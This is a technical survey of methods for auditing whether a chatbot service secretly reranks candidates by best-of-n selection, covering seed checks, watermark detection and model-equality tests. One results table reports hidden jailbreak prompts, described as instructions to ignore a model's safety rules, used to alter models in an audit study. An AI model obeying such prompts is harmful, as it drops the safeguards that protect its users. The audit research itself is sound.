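*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) distils best-of-n selection into a model by minimising the model's KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution. On controlled generation and summarisation, this model came closer to the performance of real best-of-n selection than the other trained models in the comparison. Distillation worked less well in *FASTER* (2026), which applied it to policies that choose actions rather than words. The distilled policy did substantially worse than the paper's own method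 of filtering candidates, which the paper attributes to a score that kept changing during training. A chatbot operator can keep the reward model fixed, so this is only weak evidence that distillation would fail for chatbots.

### What a known reference model adds

With a known reference model, an auditor can check how strongly the service shifts answers that start from different probabilities. The simplest test uses questions with two possible answers. Suppose the operator's score always favours "yes", and the reference model says "yes" with known probability p. The new probability q then depends on the cause:

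- Best-of-n selection raises "yes" to its ceiling, q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.
- Training on the score with a KL penalty adds a constant to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The penalty charges the model for moving away from the reference model. The best possible trained model multiplies each reply's probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results. The constant is therefore the score gap between the two answers divided by β.
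- Temperature multiplies the log-odds by 1/T.

On any single question, some penalty strength reproduces the effect of selection exactly, so the auditor has to compare results across questions. Best-of-4 selection raises the probability of "yes" from 20% to 59%. Training matches this if it multiplies the odds of "yes" by 5.77, which adds 1.75 to the log-odds. No temperature can produce that rise, so the last column below uses T = 0.5.

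| "Yes" in the reference model | Best-of-4 selection | Training with a KL penalty | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 59% | 59% | 6% |
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 50% |

Selection affects a rare answer less than training does, and a common answer more. It adds 1.46 to the log-odds of "yes" at p = 5%, 1.75 at 20% and 2.71 at 50%. Four draws often fail to produce a "yes" when it is rare, but hardly ever when it is common.

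The even question separates selection from training best. Take training as the null hypothesis, with a 5% false positive rate and 90% power. The normal approximation gives

m ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.852 × 0.148) + 1.282 × √(0.9375 × 0.0625)) / (0.9375 − 0.852)]² ≈ 110

At the 1% false positive rate used earlier, the number of queries rises to about 180. The question with p = 5% would need about 640 queries even at the 5% false positive rate, because 19% and 23% are much closer together.

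These counts assume that the auditor already knows how strong the training would be. In practice, the auditor would have to estimate that from the service's answers to the 20% question. By a rough calculation, the auditor would then need about 150 queries on each of the two questions, or 300 in all. The auditor must also know p for the service's hidden prompt, and the replies must be independent.

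The weakest assumption is that the score gap between "yes" and "no" is the same for every question. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the size of the gap. If the gap were 55% larger on the 50% question than on the 20% question, training would produce 94%, the same as selection. An auditor with the operator's reward model could measure the gaps. Without it, they could ask many questions at each value of p and hope the gaps average out, but that works only if the gaps don't tend to grow with p.

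Even with equal gaps, the test can't separate selection from distillation. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n selection is exactly the optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward is essentially the logarithm of a reply's rank and β is 1/(n − 1), with a small correction for repeated replies. Their method trains a model towards this optimum, and a model that reached it would follow the selection curve in every row of the table. The comparison can therefore give evidence against ordinary training on a fixed score, but it can't show that the operator draws more than one candidate.

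It can't rule selection out either. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a version of selection that adds randomness to the final choice gives results that approach those of KL-penalised training as n grows. Suppose an operator draws 16 candidates and picks one at random, giving each "yes" 5.77 times the weight of each "no". On the even question, this system answers "yes" about 84% of the time, which is almost the same rate as training produces.

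### When selection and training converge

Some theoretical results suggest that even strict best-of-n selection is nearly the same as KL-penalised training. Yang and colleagues prove that the per-token KL divergence between the two methods goes to zero as replies get longer, assuming that the model chooses each token independently, that a reply's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and that the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text, with a score that adds up over neighbouring stretches.

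This result has little bearing on a chatbot that draws four candidates. At 0.1 nats per token, a reply of 100 tokens would need e^10, or about 22,000, candidates. Also, an auditor tests whole replies, and the divergence over a whole reply can remain large even when the divergence per token vanishes. If two systems differ by 0.0001 nats per token, replies of 1,000 tokens differ by 0.1 nats. An auditor who knew both distributions exactly could then tell the systems apart with a few dozen replies.

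Simulations by Yang and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution because they include small n. With random models and scores over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two methods was at most 0.01 nats for every n from 1 to 1,000. Even an auditor who knew both distributions would need more than 400 queries to detect a difference of that size. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence was below 0.5 nats, so some differences could be large enough for an auditor to detect quickly.

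These results compare the two methods on one prompt at a time, so they don't contradict the table. Yang and colleagues set the KL limit separately for each prompt, which amounts to choosing a new penalty strength each time. Ordinary training uses one penalty strength for all prompts, and the two-answer test exploits this. A longer list of answers to a single prompt would probably be much less useful. Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate how small the difference can get when the score is a logarithm of rank and the replies are equally likely. For n = 4 and 100 possible replies, their formula gives about 0.000025 nats.

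### Evidence beyond the replies

Logs can show whether an operator used selection only if they are complete. An operator could delete the losing candidates before handing over the logs, and the remaining entries would look like those of a service without selection. Checking that the model could have written each served reply doesn't help, because the model writes the served replies with or without selection. A useful check has to show that the operator could not choose which candidate to serve.

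A random seed can separate selection from training if someone other than the operator fixes it in advance. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and it determines every random choice that follows. The usual sampling software adds a random number to the model's raw score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. If the weights, prompt, settings and seed are all fixed, the model can write essentially only one reply.

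Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a test. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the finished reply and computes which token the agreed seed should have produced at each position. Rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but more than 98% of tokens agree. For each mismatch, the test measures how far the served token fell short of the expected one. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the test reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens.

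Karvonen and colleagues didn't try the seed test on best-of-n selection, but it should work well if the client sets the seed. To get four different candidates, the operator has to use at least three other seeds. The candidate with the agreed seed wins only a quarter of the time, so 75% of served replies would fail the check. Two long replies would then catch best-of-4 selection 94% of the time. If the operator applied best-of-4 to only 10% of replies, 30 long replies would give a 90% chance of catching it, compared with about 1,050 queries for the rank test with the real score. The seed test needs no score. A model trained to imitate selection would pass it, because that model serves its first draw.

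If the operator chooses the seed, the test cannot detect selection. The operator can generate four replies with four seeds, serve the best one and report its seed, and every token will match. Fixing the seed before generation therefore matters more than comparing the tokens accurately. The seed also has to apply to ordinary traffic, because otherwise an operator could turn selection off whenever a client sets a seed.

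The verifier also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on most commercial chatbots. Clients who ask for temperature 0 don't need an agreed seed, because the model then always picks the most likely token. But this makes all n candidates practically identical, so there is nothing to select and the service passes. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can detect heavily compressed weights from two tokens, but it can't verify how the operator sampled the text. Best-of-n selection would pass, because the winning candidate's internal calculations are genuine.

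Verifiable computation removes the need to share the weights. It lets an operator prove that it ran a particular program without revealing the program's private data. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, apply it to commercial language models:

1. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it.
2. With each reply, the operator sends a commitment to the seed and to the raw token scores.
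3. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary user asks for proof of some replies.
4. The operator proves that the committed scores and seed produce the reply, and reports how far those scores lie from the ones that the committed model gives at full precision.

Producing a proof takes hundreds of times longer than writing the reply, but the operator needs proofs for only a tiny share of requests. Routine record-keeping cut throughput by no more than about 1%. The method detects cheaper models and weights stored at lower precision by collecting evidence from thousands of audited requests.

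As published, Guo and colleagues' method would almost certainly miss best-of-n selection. The operator draws the seed itself and commits to it only after writing the reply, so it can generate four candidates, commit only to the winner, and still produce a correct proof. Guo and colleagues designed the method to catch operators who cheat to save money or bill for more tokens, and they explicitly exclude deviations that increase computing costs, as selection does.

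Changing the order of the steps would close most of this gap. The operator could commit to a secret number before it sees the prompt, and the user could send a random number with the prompt. If the system computes the seed from both, neither side can steer the draw, and a best-of-4 winner would have the right seed only a quarter of the time. However, the committed program could still generate four candidates from one seed and use the reranker to pick the best. The proof would show only that the operator ran this program faithfully. The operator would therefore also have to prove that the program makes a single draw, and commit to any hidden prompt it adds.

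## Experiments that recover hidden sampling settings

No published experiment appears to have tried the tests described so far on a chatbot with a known reranker. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set some other hidden rule and then tried to recover it from the replies. They mostly succeeded, but nearly all of those rules act on one word at a time, and the recovery methods tend to depend on that.

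### Counting the words that never appear

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it might keep two words at one point in a reply and 200 at another.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, recovered both settings with prompts that should have many equally likely answers, such as "List of adverbs chosen completely randomly". If the service uses top-k sampling, the number of different first words can't exceed k. They sent two such prompts repeatedly, one for nouns and one for adverbs, until both had produced the same number of different first words and each prompt's rarest word had appeared at least twice.

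Ippolito and colleagues tried this on four older models, each with 100 values of k between 1 and 500. The average error ranged from 0.9 for GPT-2 XL to 2.3 for BLOOM-3B, and 71% to 81% of guesses were within 5 of the true value. These figures are inconsistent if the errors are absolute, because 20% of the guesses for GPT-2 XL missed by at least 6, which alone would make its average at least 1.2. Overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out in the averages.

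Estimating p also requires the model's probabilities for each answer. If a service only ever names seven months, p is roughly the total probability of the seven most likely months in the unrestricted model. The estimates got worse when the probabilities came from a different model.

To tell top-k sampling from top-p sampling, the auditor compares prompts with very different numbers of possible answers, such as 504 adverbs and 13 months (the list includes Ramadan). Top-k sampling gives a similar number of distinct answers for both prompts, while top-p sampling gives many more for the adverbs. The methods are identical when k = 1 and p = 0, because both then always choose the most likely word.

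Four prompts, with 115 to 500 replies each, gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86 for ChatGPT releases from December 2022 and January 2023, averaging 0.81. Outsiders can't check these estimates because they don't know the true setting. One prompt asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, and its replies included only 14 of the 20 numbers.

Best-of-4 selection could produce the same count. Suppose the model is equally likely to roll each of the 20 numbers, and the score ranks them in a fixed order. The lowest-ranked number then appears only if all four candidates give it, a probability of (1/20)^4, or 1 in 160,000. Summing each number's chance of being absent from 115 replies gives about 6.3 missing numbers, so an auditor should expect to see about 14 different numbers.

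The auditor could distinguish selection from top-p sampling by how often each number appears. Under top-p sampling, the 14 remaining numbers would be about equally common and the other six would never appear. Under selection, the top-ranked number would make up 18.5% of replies, and some of the missing numbers would eventually appear, so after 1,000 replies the auditor should have seen about 17 of the 20. However, a real reward model is unlikely to score one dice roll much higher than another, so this is a poor prompt for detecting selection.

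The model itself may also favor some answers over others. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to draw numbers from a uniform distribution and varied the temperature, top-p and top-k. The numbers failed a statistical test for uniformity at practically every setting, and raising the temperature as far as 10 mostly made the answers harder to read. A missing answer is therefore evidence of a hidden rule only if the auditor knows how often the reference model gives that answer.

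Ippolito and colleagues warn that a cache or a reused random seed can make a service look as if it always takes the most likely word. They add that if a service sends each query at random to one of five models, and each model always gives its most likely answer, the result can look like top-k sampling with k = 5. They also warn that the sampling method might vary between prompts, between users in an A/B test, or over time. All of these could also mislead an audit for selection.

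### Testing for one decoding method after another

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* tests for the common methods in a fixed order. It needs the replies and the model's own probabilities for its two most likely next words. After checking whether the replies vary at all, it goes on as follows:

1. If the replies never vary, the auditor asks for the same reply at increasing lengths. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word, so the earlier words stay the same. Beam search keeps several partial replies and returns the most probable one, so earlier words can change. In one example, "Students opened their doors to the public" became "Students opened their doors for the first time" when the reply grew by one word.
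2. If the replies do vary, the auditor estimates the temperature from the odds between two words, as T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂). Top-k and top-p sampling rescale the words they keep by the same factor, so they don't affect this ratio.
3. The auditor counts the different next words after several prompts. The same count every time indicates top-k sampling.
4. Otherwise, once the auditor has allowed for temperature, the ratio p/q for any remaining word estimates the setting for top-p sampling.
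5. If that ratio changes from one position to another, the service probably applies top-k sampling before top-p sampling.

In tests on simulated services built on GPT-2, the procedure distinguished greedy decoding from beam search in all 1,000 services and identified the full combination of methods in all 100 services with random settings. Estimating the temperature accurately took about 10,000 queries. Finding k took from 700 queries at k = 30 to 8,000 at k = 100, and up to 20,000 when the temperature was 0.8. The worst case took about 400,000 queries, but they were short enough to cost only $0.80 to $40 in total, depending on the version of GPT-3.

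The procedure doesn't account for selection, so it would attribute a reranked service's outputs to some mixture of temperature and cut-offs. The temperature formula can sometimes expose this error. In the earlier example, best-of-4 selection raised "yes" from 20% to 59%, which gives a temperature of −3.8 in the formula. Real sampling temperatures are never negative, so temperature alone can't explain the change. This test is equivalent to the order-reversal check and also fails if the score favours the more common answer.

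The test for beam search suggests a more useful test for best-of-n selection. When a model draws a single reply, the length limit doesn't affect the probability of each opening word, because the model picks that word before it writes the rest. Under best-of-n selection the limit does affect it, because the score covers the whole reply. Many APIs let the caller cap the length, so an auditor could compare the openings of full replies with those of replies capped at one or two words.

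Suppose 50% of capped replies and 60% of full replies open with "Sure". Detecting that difference takes about 640 replies of each kind, at the same 1% false positive rate and 90% power as before. A low temperature, a hidden prompt or training on the score shouldn't cause this difference, because none of them depends on the cap. The proof that replies alone can't separate selection from training doesn't apply to this test, because it constructs a new model for each prompt, while here a single model would need two different distributions for the same opening word.

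The test fails if the operator scores full-length candidates and shortens only the winner, or selects after every few words. It can also give a false positive if the software gives the model its length limit. Chat windows usually have no length cap, and in a model that reasons before answering, a cap may cut off the hidden reasoning instead of the answer. The method is untested on a real reranker, so it needs a trial on a system with known settings.

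### Detecting watermarks

Watermarking closely resembles selection because it makes some replies more likely than others. It does this with a secret key, which anyone who holds it can later use to recognise the text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) describes tests for three families of watermark. The auditor controls only the prompt and doesn't know the temperature.

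A Red-Green watermark uses a key and the last few words to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones more likely. The test prompts the model to complete a sentence that ends in a repeated digit, using a random fruit from a list of four. It combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and collects 100 replies for each pair, or 9,000 in total. If a digit shifts the choice of fruit in the same way after every opening, a watermark is the likely cause. The watermark's effect can be compared with the model's other variation even when the temperature is unknown, because temperature scales both by the same factor.

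Fixed-Sampling watermarks replace the random numbers used in sampling with a secret list, and each reply starts at a random place in that list. The same prompt can therefore have only as many different replies as the list has entries. The test for these watermarks collects 1,000 replies of 50 tokens to the prompt "This is the story of". An ordinary model should give 1,000 different texts, while a list of 256 entries gives about 251 and a list of 2,048 gives about 791. A low temperature can also cause repeats, but longer replies prevent this. Slightly more than 200 tokens should be enough even at a temperature of 0.4.

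**Cache-Augmented watermarks** turn off when the last few words have occurred recently. The test has the chatbot choose between two fruits 75 times in a context already in the cache and 75 times in a fresh one. Both sets use the same temperature, so a difference between their results suggests a watermark.

The three watermark tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 at GPT-4o's November 2024 prices. On seven open models, each test typically detected only the family of watermarks it was designed for, though the Red-Green test missed the watermark in two of eight settings on Qwen2-7B. On models without a watermark, the false positive rate at the 5% significance level ranged from 0% to 10%. Most of the tests still worked when the provider left every second reply unmarked. None of the tests found evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

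These tests don't need a reference model, because the auditor can change the watermark's effect by changing a digit or refreshing the cache. The auditor has no comparable way to change how a reranker scores replies, although the length cap comes close. The Red-Green test would probably miss selection, because a reward model that scores mangoes highly would favour them after every digit, and the test would attribute this to the language model's own word probabilities.

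The Fixed-Sampling test would do no better, because replies of 50 tokens hardly ever repeat, with or without selection.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single test for several kinds of watermark. The test checks whether the same change of key shifts the answers to two similar prompts in the same way. It uses the order of the answers instead of their frequencies, which makes it less sensitive to temperature. One of its two versions needed about 1,000 samples, and the other needed at least 10,000. Results for unwatermarked models fluctuated at temperatures below 0.5.

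A provider can hide from this test by choosing a key at random for each reply. When Liu and colleagues alternated at random between a key and its mirror image, the simpler version's similarity measure fell from 0.42 to 0.05, close to the 0.02 of an unmarked model. A provider could likewise hide best-of-2 selection by serving the better or worse candidate with equal probability. The density of ranks would then be the average of 2u and 2(1 − u), which is 1, the same as without selection. But the replies would be no better on average than single draws, despite the extra computation.

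Google's SynthID-Text watermark selects each word through a knockout tournament among candidates, with a secret score deciding each match. Gloaguen and colleagues detected it on Gemma 7B with their Red-Green test, but only when the number of repeated digits exactly matched the number of preceding words that the watermark uses. They found no sign of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which fits Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark only on the web and in the app.

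*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, sets out three conditions for interpreting this test. The model's answer must be uncertain for every combination of opening and digit, the keys must stay reasonably stable, and the digits must not affect the answer for reasons unrelated to a watermark. A model might, for instance, answer "plums" more often after a row of sevens even without a watermark. An auditor looking for selection has the same problem with any trait that might be common in the model's outputs anyway.

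### Watermarks that choose among longer candidates

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a watermark that works by best-of-n selection. The system draws several candidate texts, uses a secret key to score each one based on its short word sequences, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. It can do this for a whole reply or for one block at a time, and shorter blocks make the watermark stronger.

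Bahri and Wieting prove that this selection doesn't change the distribution of the output, as long as the scores of different word sequences behave like independent random numbers. The score has nothing to do with what the text says, so selection favours no topic, tone or length. Someone without the key could therefore study the usual visible traits of thousands of replies to different prompts and find nothing, even if n were large. (With a fixed key, the same replies to a repeated prompt would keep winning, but long replies rarely repeat often enough to show it.)

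Someone who has the watermark key is in the best case from the earlier query calculations. The scores of unmarked texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by design, so they already work as ranks. If the system picks the best of four whole replies, nine replies are enough to detect the selection without a reference model. The watermark is therefore a convenient system for checking a selection test.

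*WaterMax* (2024) also selects texts by a watermark score and leaves the model unchanged. Bahri and Wieting note that it alters the output distribution, unlike their own method. It would therefore be useful for checking whether a test can detect the side effects of selection without the watermark key.

### Reading settings from whole replies

Selection acts on whole replies, so methods that analyse whole texts might be more promising. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to identify the settings of Grover, a model that writes news articles. Given one article of up to 500 tokens, the best classifier correctly identified whether top-p was 0.95, 0.90 or 0.85 about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Its accuracy was about 70% when the values were more widely spaced, at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75.

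Classifiers that ignored word order did almost as well as those that used it, so most of the evidence came from word choice. Selection for warmth or length could well leave similar traces. But the classifier requires labelled examples, which an auditor would have to produce by running selection on a reference model. Tay and colleagues generated roughly 90,000 articles for each setting.

A classifier trained at one setting may also fail at another. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text on 37 sampling configurations. Changing only the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, could make a near-perfect detector fail completely.

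Researchers can also estimate temperature from finished text. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs a text through a model and finds the temperature at which the chosen words would be as likely, on average, as the model predicts. The method generally worked well when the same model had written the text, and reasonably well for related models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families. It worked badly for Gemma and Phi models and at very low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text.

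This estimate could help to distinguish a change in temperature from selection, because selection barely affects it in long replies. Suppose an operator picks the most probable of four replies, each 200 tokens long. If the log-probabilities of the tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, selection lowers the estimated temperature only from 1.0 to about 0.93. With 800-token replies, the estimate would be about 0.97. A much lower estimate would suggest that the operator had lowered the temperature. By contrast, the rank test by Zhu and colleagues also reacts to changes in temperature and top-p, so a positive result doesn't identify the cause.

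### A validation experiment for selection

Before using a selection test on a live service, researchers should try it on an open model with known settings. One team would run the model behind an API and set the hidden rules. A second team would audit it without knowing them, and would fix its scores and thresholds in advance. A reasonable set of conditions would be:

- **Candidates:** n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, plus best-of-4 selection on only 20% of replies.
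- **Scores:** a public reward model, a classifier that predicts whether the user will write back, reply length, and a watermark key of the kind that Bahri and Wieting describe.
- **Temperatures:** 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0.
- **Hidden prompts:** none, a single space, a neutral sentence, and an instruction to be warm and end with a question.
- **Auditor's knowledge:** the real score, a substitute score or no score, with a reference model that either includes the hidden prompt or lacks it.

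The experiment needs prompts whose replies the score can distinguish. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a score can agree well with quality overall without distinguishing between replies to the same prompt. The researchers should therefore report the correlation between the real and substitute scores for replies to the same prompt.

The experiment should include services that look reranked but aren't:

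| Service | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|
| Single draws, exact reference model | No difference |
| Single draws, lower temperature than the reference model | Different, but not selection |
| Single draws, added hidden prompt | Different, but not selection |
| Single draws from a model trained to imitate best-of-4 selection | Different, but not selection |
| Best-of-4 selection by the reward model | Selection |
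| Best-of-4 selection by a watermark key | Selection if the auditor has the key, otherwise no difference |

The imitation model is the hardest case. Tests based on ranks should confuse it with real selection, but the length-cap test shouldn't.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many audits. If 10 out of 1,000 audits without selection raise an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With one alarm in 100 audits, it would run from 0.03% to 5.4%. If each audit uses 300 prompts, with one served reply and two reference replies per prompt, 1,000 audits need 900,000 replies. At 200 tokens each, that is 180 million tokens, which is affordable with a small open model. Power can be measured less precisely, and 200 audits per condition would measure a power of 90% to within about four percentage points.

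The researchers should also report how often the test falsely detects selection for each lookalike, such as a hidden prompt. These rates matter more than the ordinary false positive rate because a live service will almost always differ from the auditor's reference model in some way. A test that detects best-of-4 selection 95% of the time would be nearly useless on a real chatbot if it also falsely detected selection for half of the hidden prompts.

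They should also compare the actual number of queries with the earlier calculations. If it is much higher, the cause is probably ties or dependence between replies.

The experiment should also measure how well the test estimates n, which is w/(1 − w) when the served reply wins a fraction w of its comparisons. If it wins 240 of 300, the estimate is 4, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 5.5. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to distinguish best-of-4 from best-of-16, but not best-of-4 from best-of-5. The experiment should cover at least two model families, because a study that used only Llama would have missed the Red-Green test's failures on Qwen2-7B.

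## Audits that compare a live service with a reference model

Several research groups have tested whether a live service's replies match those of a known model. Most want to catch providers who secretly serve a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one such audit. It leaves out changes to temperature and decoding because they bring no extra profit to a gateway that bills by the token. Best-of-n selection raises the operator's costs, so auditors looking for secret cost-cutting have little reason to test for it. Their tests might still detect it, since selection also makes a service's replies differ from the reference model's.

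### Measuring the distance between two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service with a reference model through a distance that needs only the text of the replies. It works as follows:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from the reference model.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character. Pad shorter replies to equal length.
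3. Average this count over pairs of reference replies, over pairs of service replies, and over mixed pairs with one reply from each source.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Use a permutation test, or draw fresh sets from the reference model, to see how large the distance gets by chance.

If the two sources are the same, mixed pairs match as often as pairs from a single source, and the distance is close to zero. In the earlier example, the reference model answers "yes" 20% of the time and a best-of-4 service does so 59% of the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.68, two service replies with probability 0.52, and a mixed pair with probability 0.45, so the distance is about 0.30.

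Squaring the change in each answer's frequency and adding the results gives the same number: 0.39² + 0.39² ≈ 0.30. For longer replies, the distance is the sum of such terms over all positions. The test therefore compares only how often each token or character appears at each position, so it suits changes that affect the whole text.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models from the Mistral and Llama families, with replies of up to 50 tokens that continued random snippets of Wikipedia. The altered versions had a watermark or stored their weights at lower precision. With about ten replies per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples.

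Selection would often be harder to detect. If it raised the share of replies that open with "Sure" from 50% to 60%, the first position would add only 0.02 to the distance, and random variation at the other positions could easily hide that increase. By the earlier calculation, testing the first word alone would take about 640 replies from each source, compared with 250 here. More frequent closing questions would be even harder to detect, because their position varies with reply length and a 50-token limit may cut them off.

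In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. They set the test's false positive rate at 1% and required it to detect a difference in at least half of ten repetitions. They flagged eleven endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

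Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the printed examples show a loss of variety. When asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's service gave the same publisher and year in all three examples, while the reference model gave different details. A lower temperature than the one requested would explain this, and selection that favours likely text might too. The distance can't distinguish the two, and Gao and colleagues don't identify the cause.

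### Ranking each reply among reference replies

The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues scores replies instead of comparing their characters. It uses 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model.

The score measures how unexpected a reply is under the reference model. At each position, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the test takes the logarithm of the actual token's rank. The average of these logarithms over the reply is its log-rank. Zhu and colleagues chose this score from five candidates because it best separated altered models from the originals.

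The auditor then finds the share of the 100 reference replies that score below the service's reply, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test checks this by sorting the 100 shares and adding up their squared distances from an evenly spaced sequence. A large total triggers an alarm, with a 5% false positive rate.

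To test partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the replies with replies from an altered model. They report the power AUC, which is the average power over this range. A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Change to the model | Power AUC of the rank test | Power AUC of the character test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
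| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The hidden prompts were instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, so they probably changed the replies far more than "be warm" would. A test that missed every substitution below about 11% and detected every one above that would have a power AUC of 0.89. The character test used the same number of service replies, but from only ten prompts.

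Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. This is a weakness when auditing for cheaper models, but it helps when auditing for best-of-n selection, because an auditor without expensive hardware could probably use an 8-bit copy as the reference model without causing many false alarms.

In their appendix on decoding settings, Zhu and colleagues used Gemma and Llama models to compare replies at various temperatures and top-p values with replies at a default of temperature 0.5 and top-p 1, on mathematics questions and ordinary conversations. The rank test detected the mismatches more reliably than the other tests. Zhu and colleagues consider detecting them desirable, since a service that ignores a customer's settings isn't delivering what the customer asked for.

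### Using a reward model as the score

This procedure would test for best-of-n selection if it used a reward model instead of the log-rank, because best-of-n selection pushes the ranks towards 1. The rest of the procedure could stay the same. Zhu and colleagues don't try this change.

With the operator's own score, 100 prompts would be more than enough to detect best-of-4 selection. With a substitute score, the bell-curve model used earlier gives a power of roughly 80% if the substitute's correlation with the real score is 0.3, and less than 20% if it is 0.1. The same figures apply to the log-rank, so the published test would miss most selection by a reward model whose scores barely correlate with how predictable a reply is.

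The published experiments cut replies off at 30 tokens, which is too short for a reward model to judge a whole answer, so the auditor should also allow full replies. The auditor should replace the Cramér–von Mises test with the sum of logarithms described earlier, because the Cramér–von Mises test is sensitive to any uneven pattern, including ones that selection doesn't produce, and this reduces its power to detect selection.

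### Honest services also differ from the reference

On live services, small technical differences can look like a different model. Zhu and colleagues tested four endpoints, and the rank test flagged two, both for a small Llama model. For a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the character test rejected in every trial, while the rank test rejected in 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the character test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

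*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that exact comparison doesn't work even without random sampling. It compared locally generated replies to 100 prompts with replies from several providers of two open models, taking the most likely token at every step. No provider's reply matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The paper also tested the character comparison on partial substitution, and the test's power fell to about the false positive rate when only 20% of replies came from an 8-bit model.

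*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by widening the null hypothesis. An honest provider may choose its own temperature, word cut-offs, repetition penalties and default system prompt, so the paper sets the alarm threshold high enough to cover 16 to 19 such configurations. When 10% of a service's replies were replaced with those of a closely related model, adapted versions of the character test and the rank test had no power to detect the substitution with 200 requests and the wider null hypothesis.

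Their own method measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, compared with a typical reply. It fits one temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most shifts that affect all replies. It then counts the replies that are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations. Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it almost never detected substitution by one version of an older model from the same family.

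Best-of-n selection would almost certainly pass this audit. About 0.13% of single draws from a bell curve lie that far above the average. Best-of-4 selection can make such outliers at most four times as common, or about one in 200 replies. The audit raises an alarm only when the number of outliers exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the type of request. Fitting the temperature would also hide part of any shift in the rest of the replies.

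An auditor can easily choose the wrong reference, as two services in this study show. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the allowed configurations, the method flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies. An auditor who runs the published weights with standard settings may therefore get outputs that differ from those of the developer's service.

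A rejection in any of these tests shows that the service differs from the reference model, but not why. An auditor testing for substitution can avoid false alarms by widening the null hypothesis to include every plausible temperature and hidden prompt. The test can still detect substitutes because they write replies that the claimed model rarely would. This doesn't work for selection, which serves only replies that the reference model could have written, so the wider null hypothesis will usually cover best-of-4 selection too.

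### Reading only the first word

An auditor who asks only whether a service has changed can also use the service itself as the reference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with "border inputs", short prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, an ordinary prompt always gets the more likely word, which stays the same after a small change to the model. At a border input, rounding errors determine which of the two words appears, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

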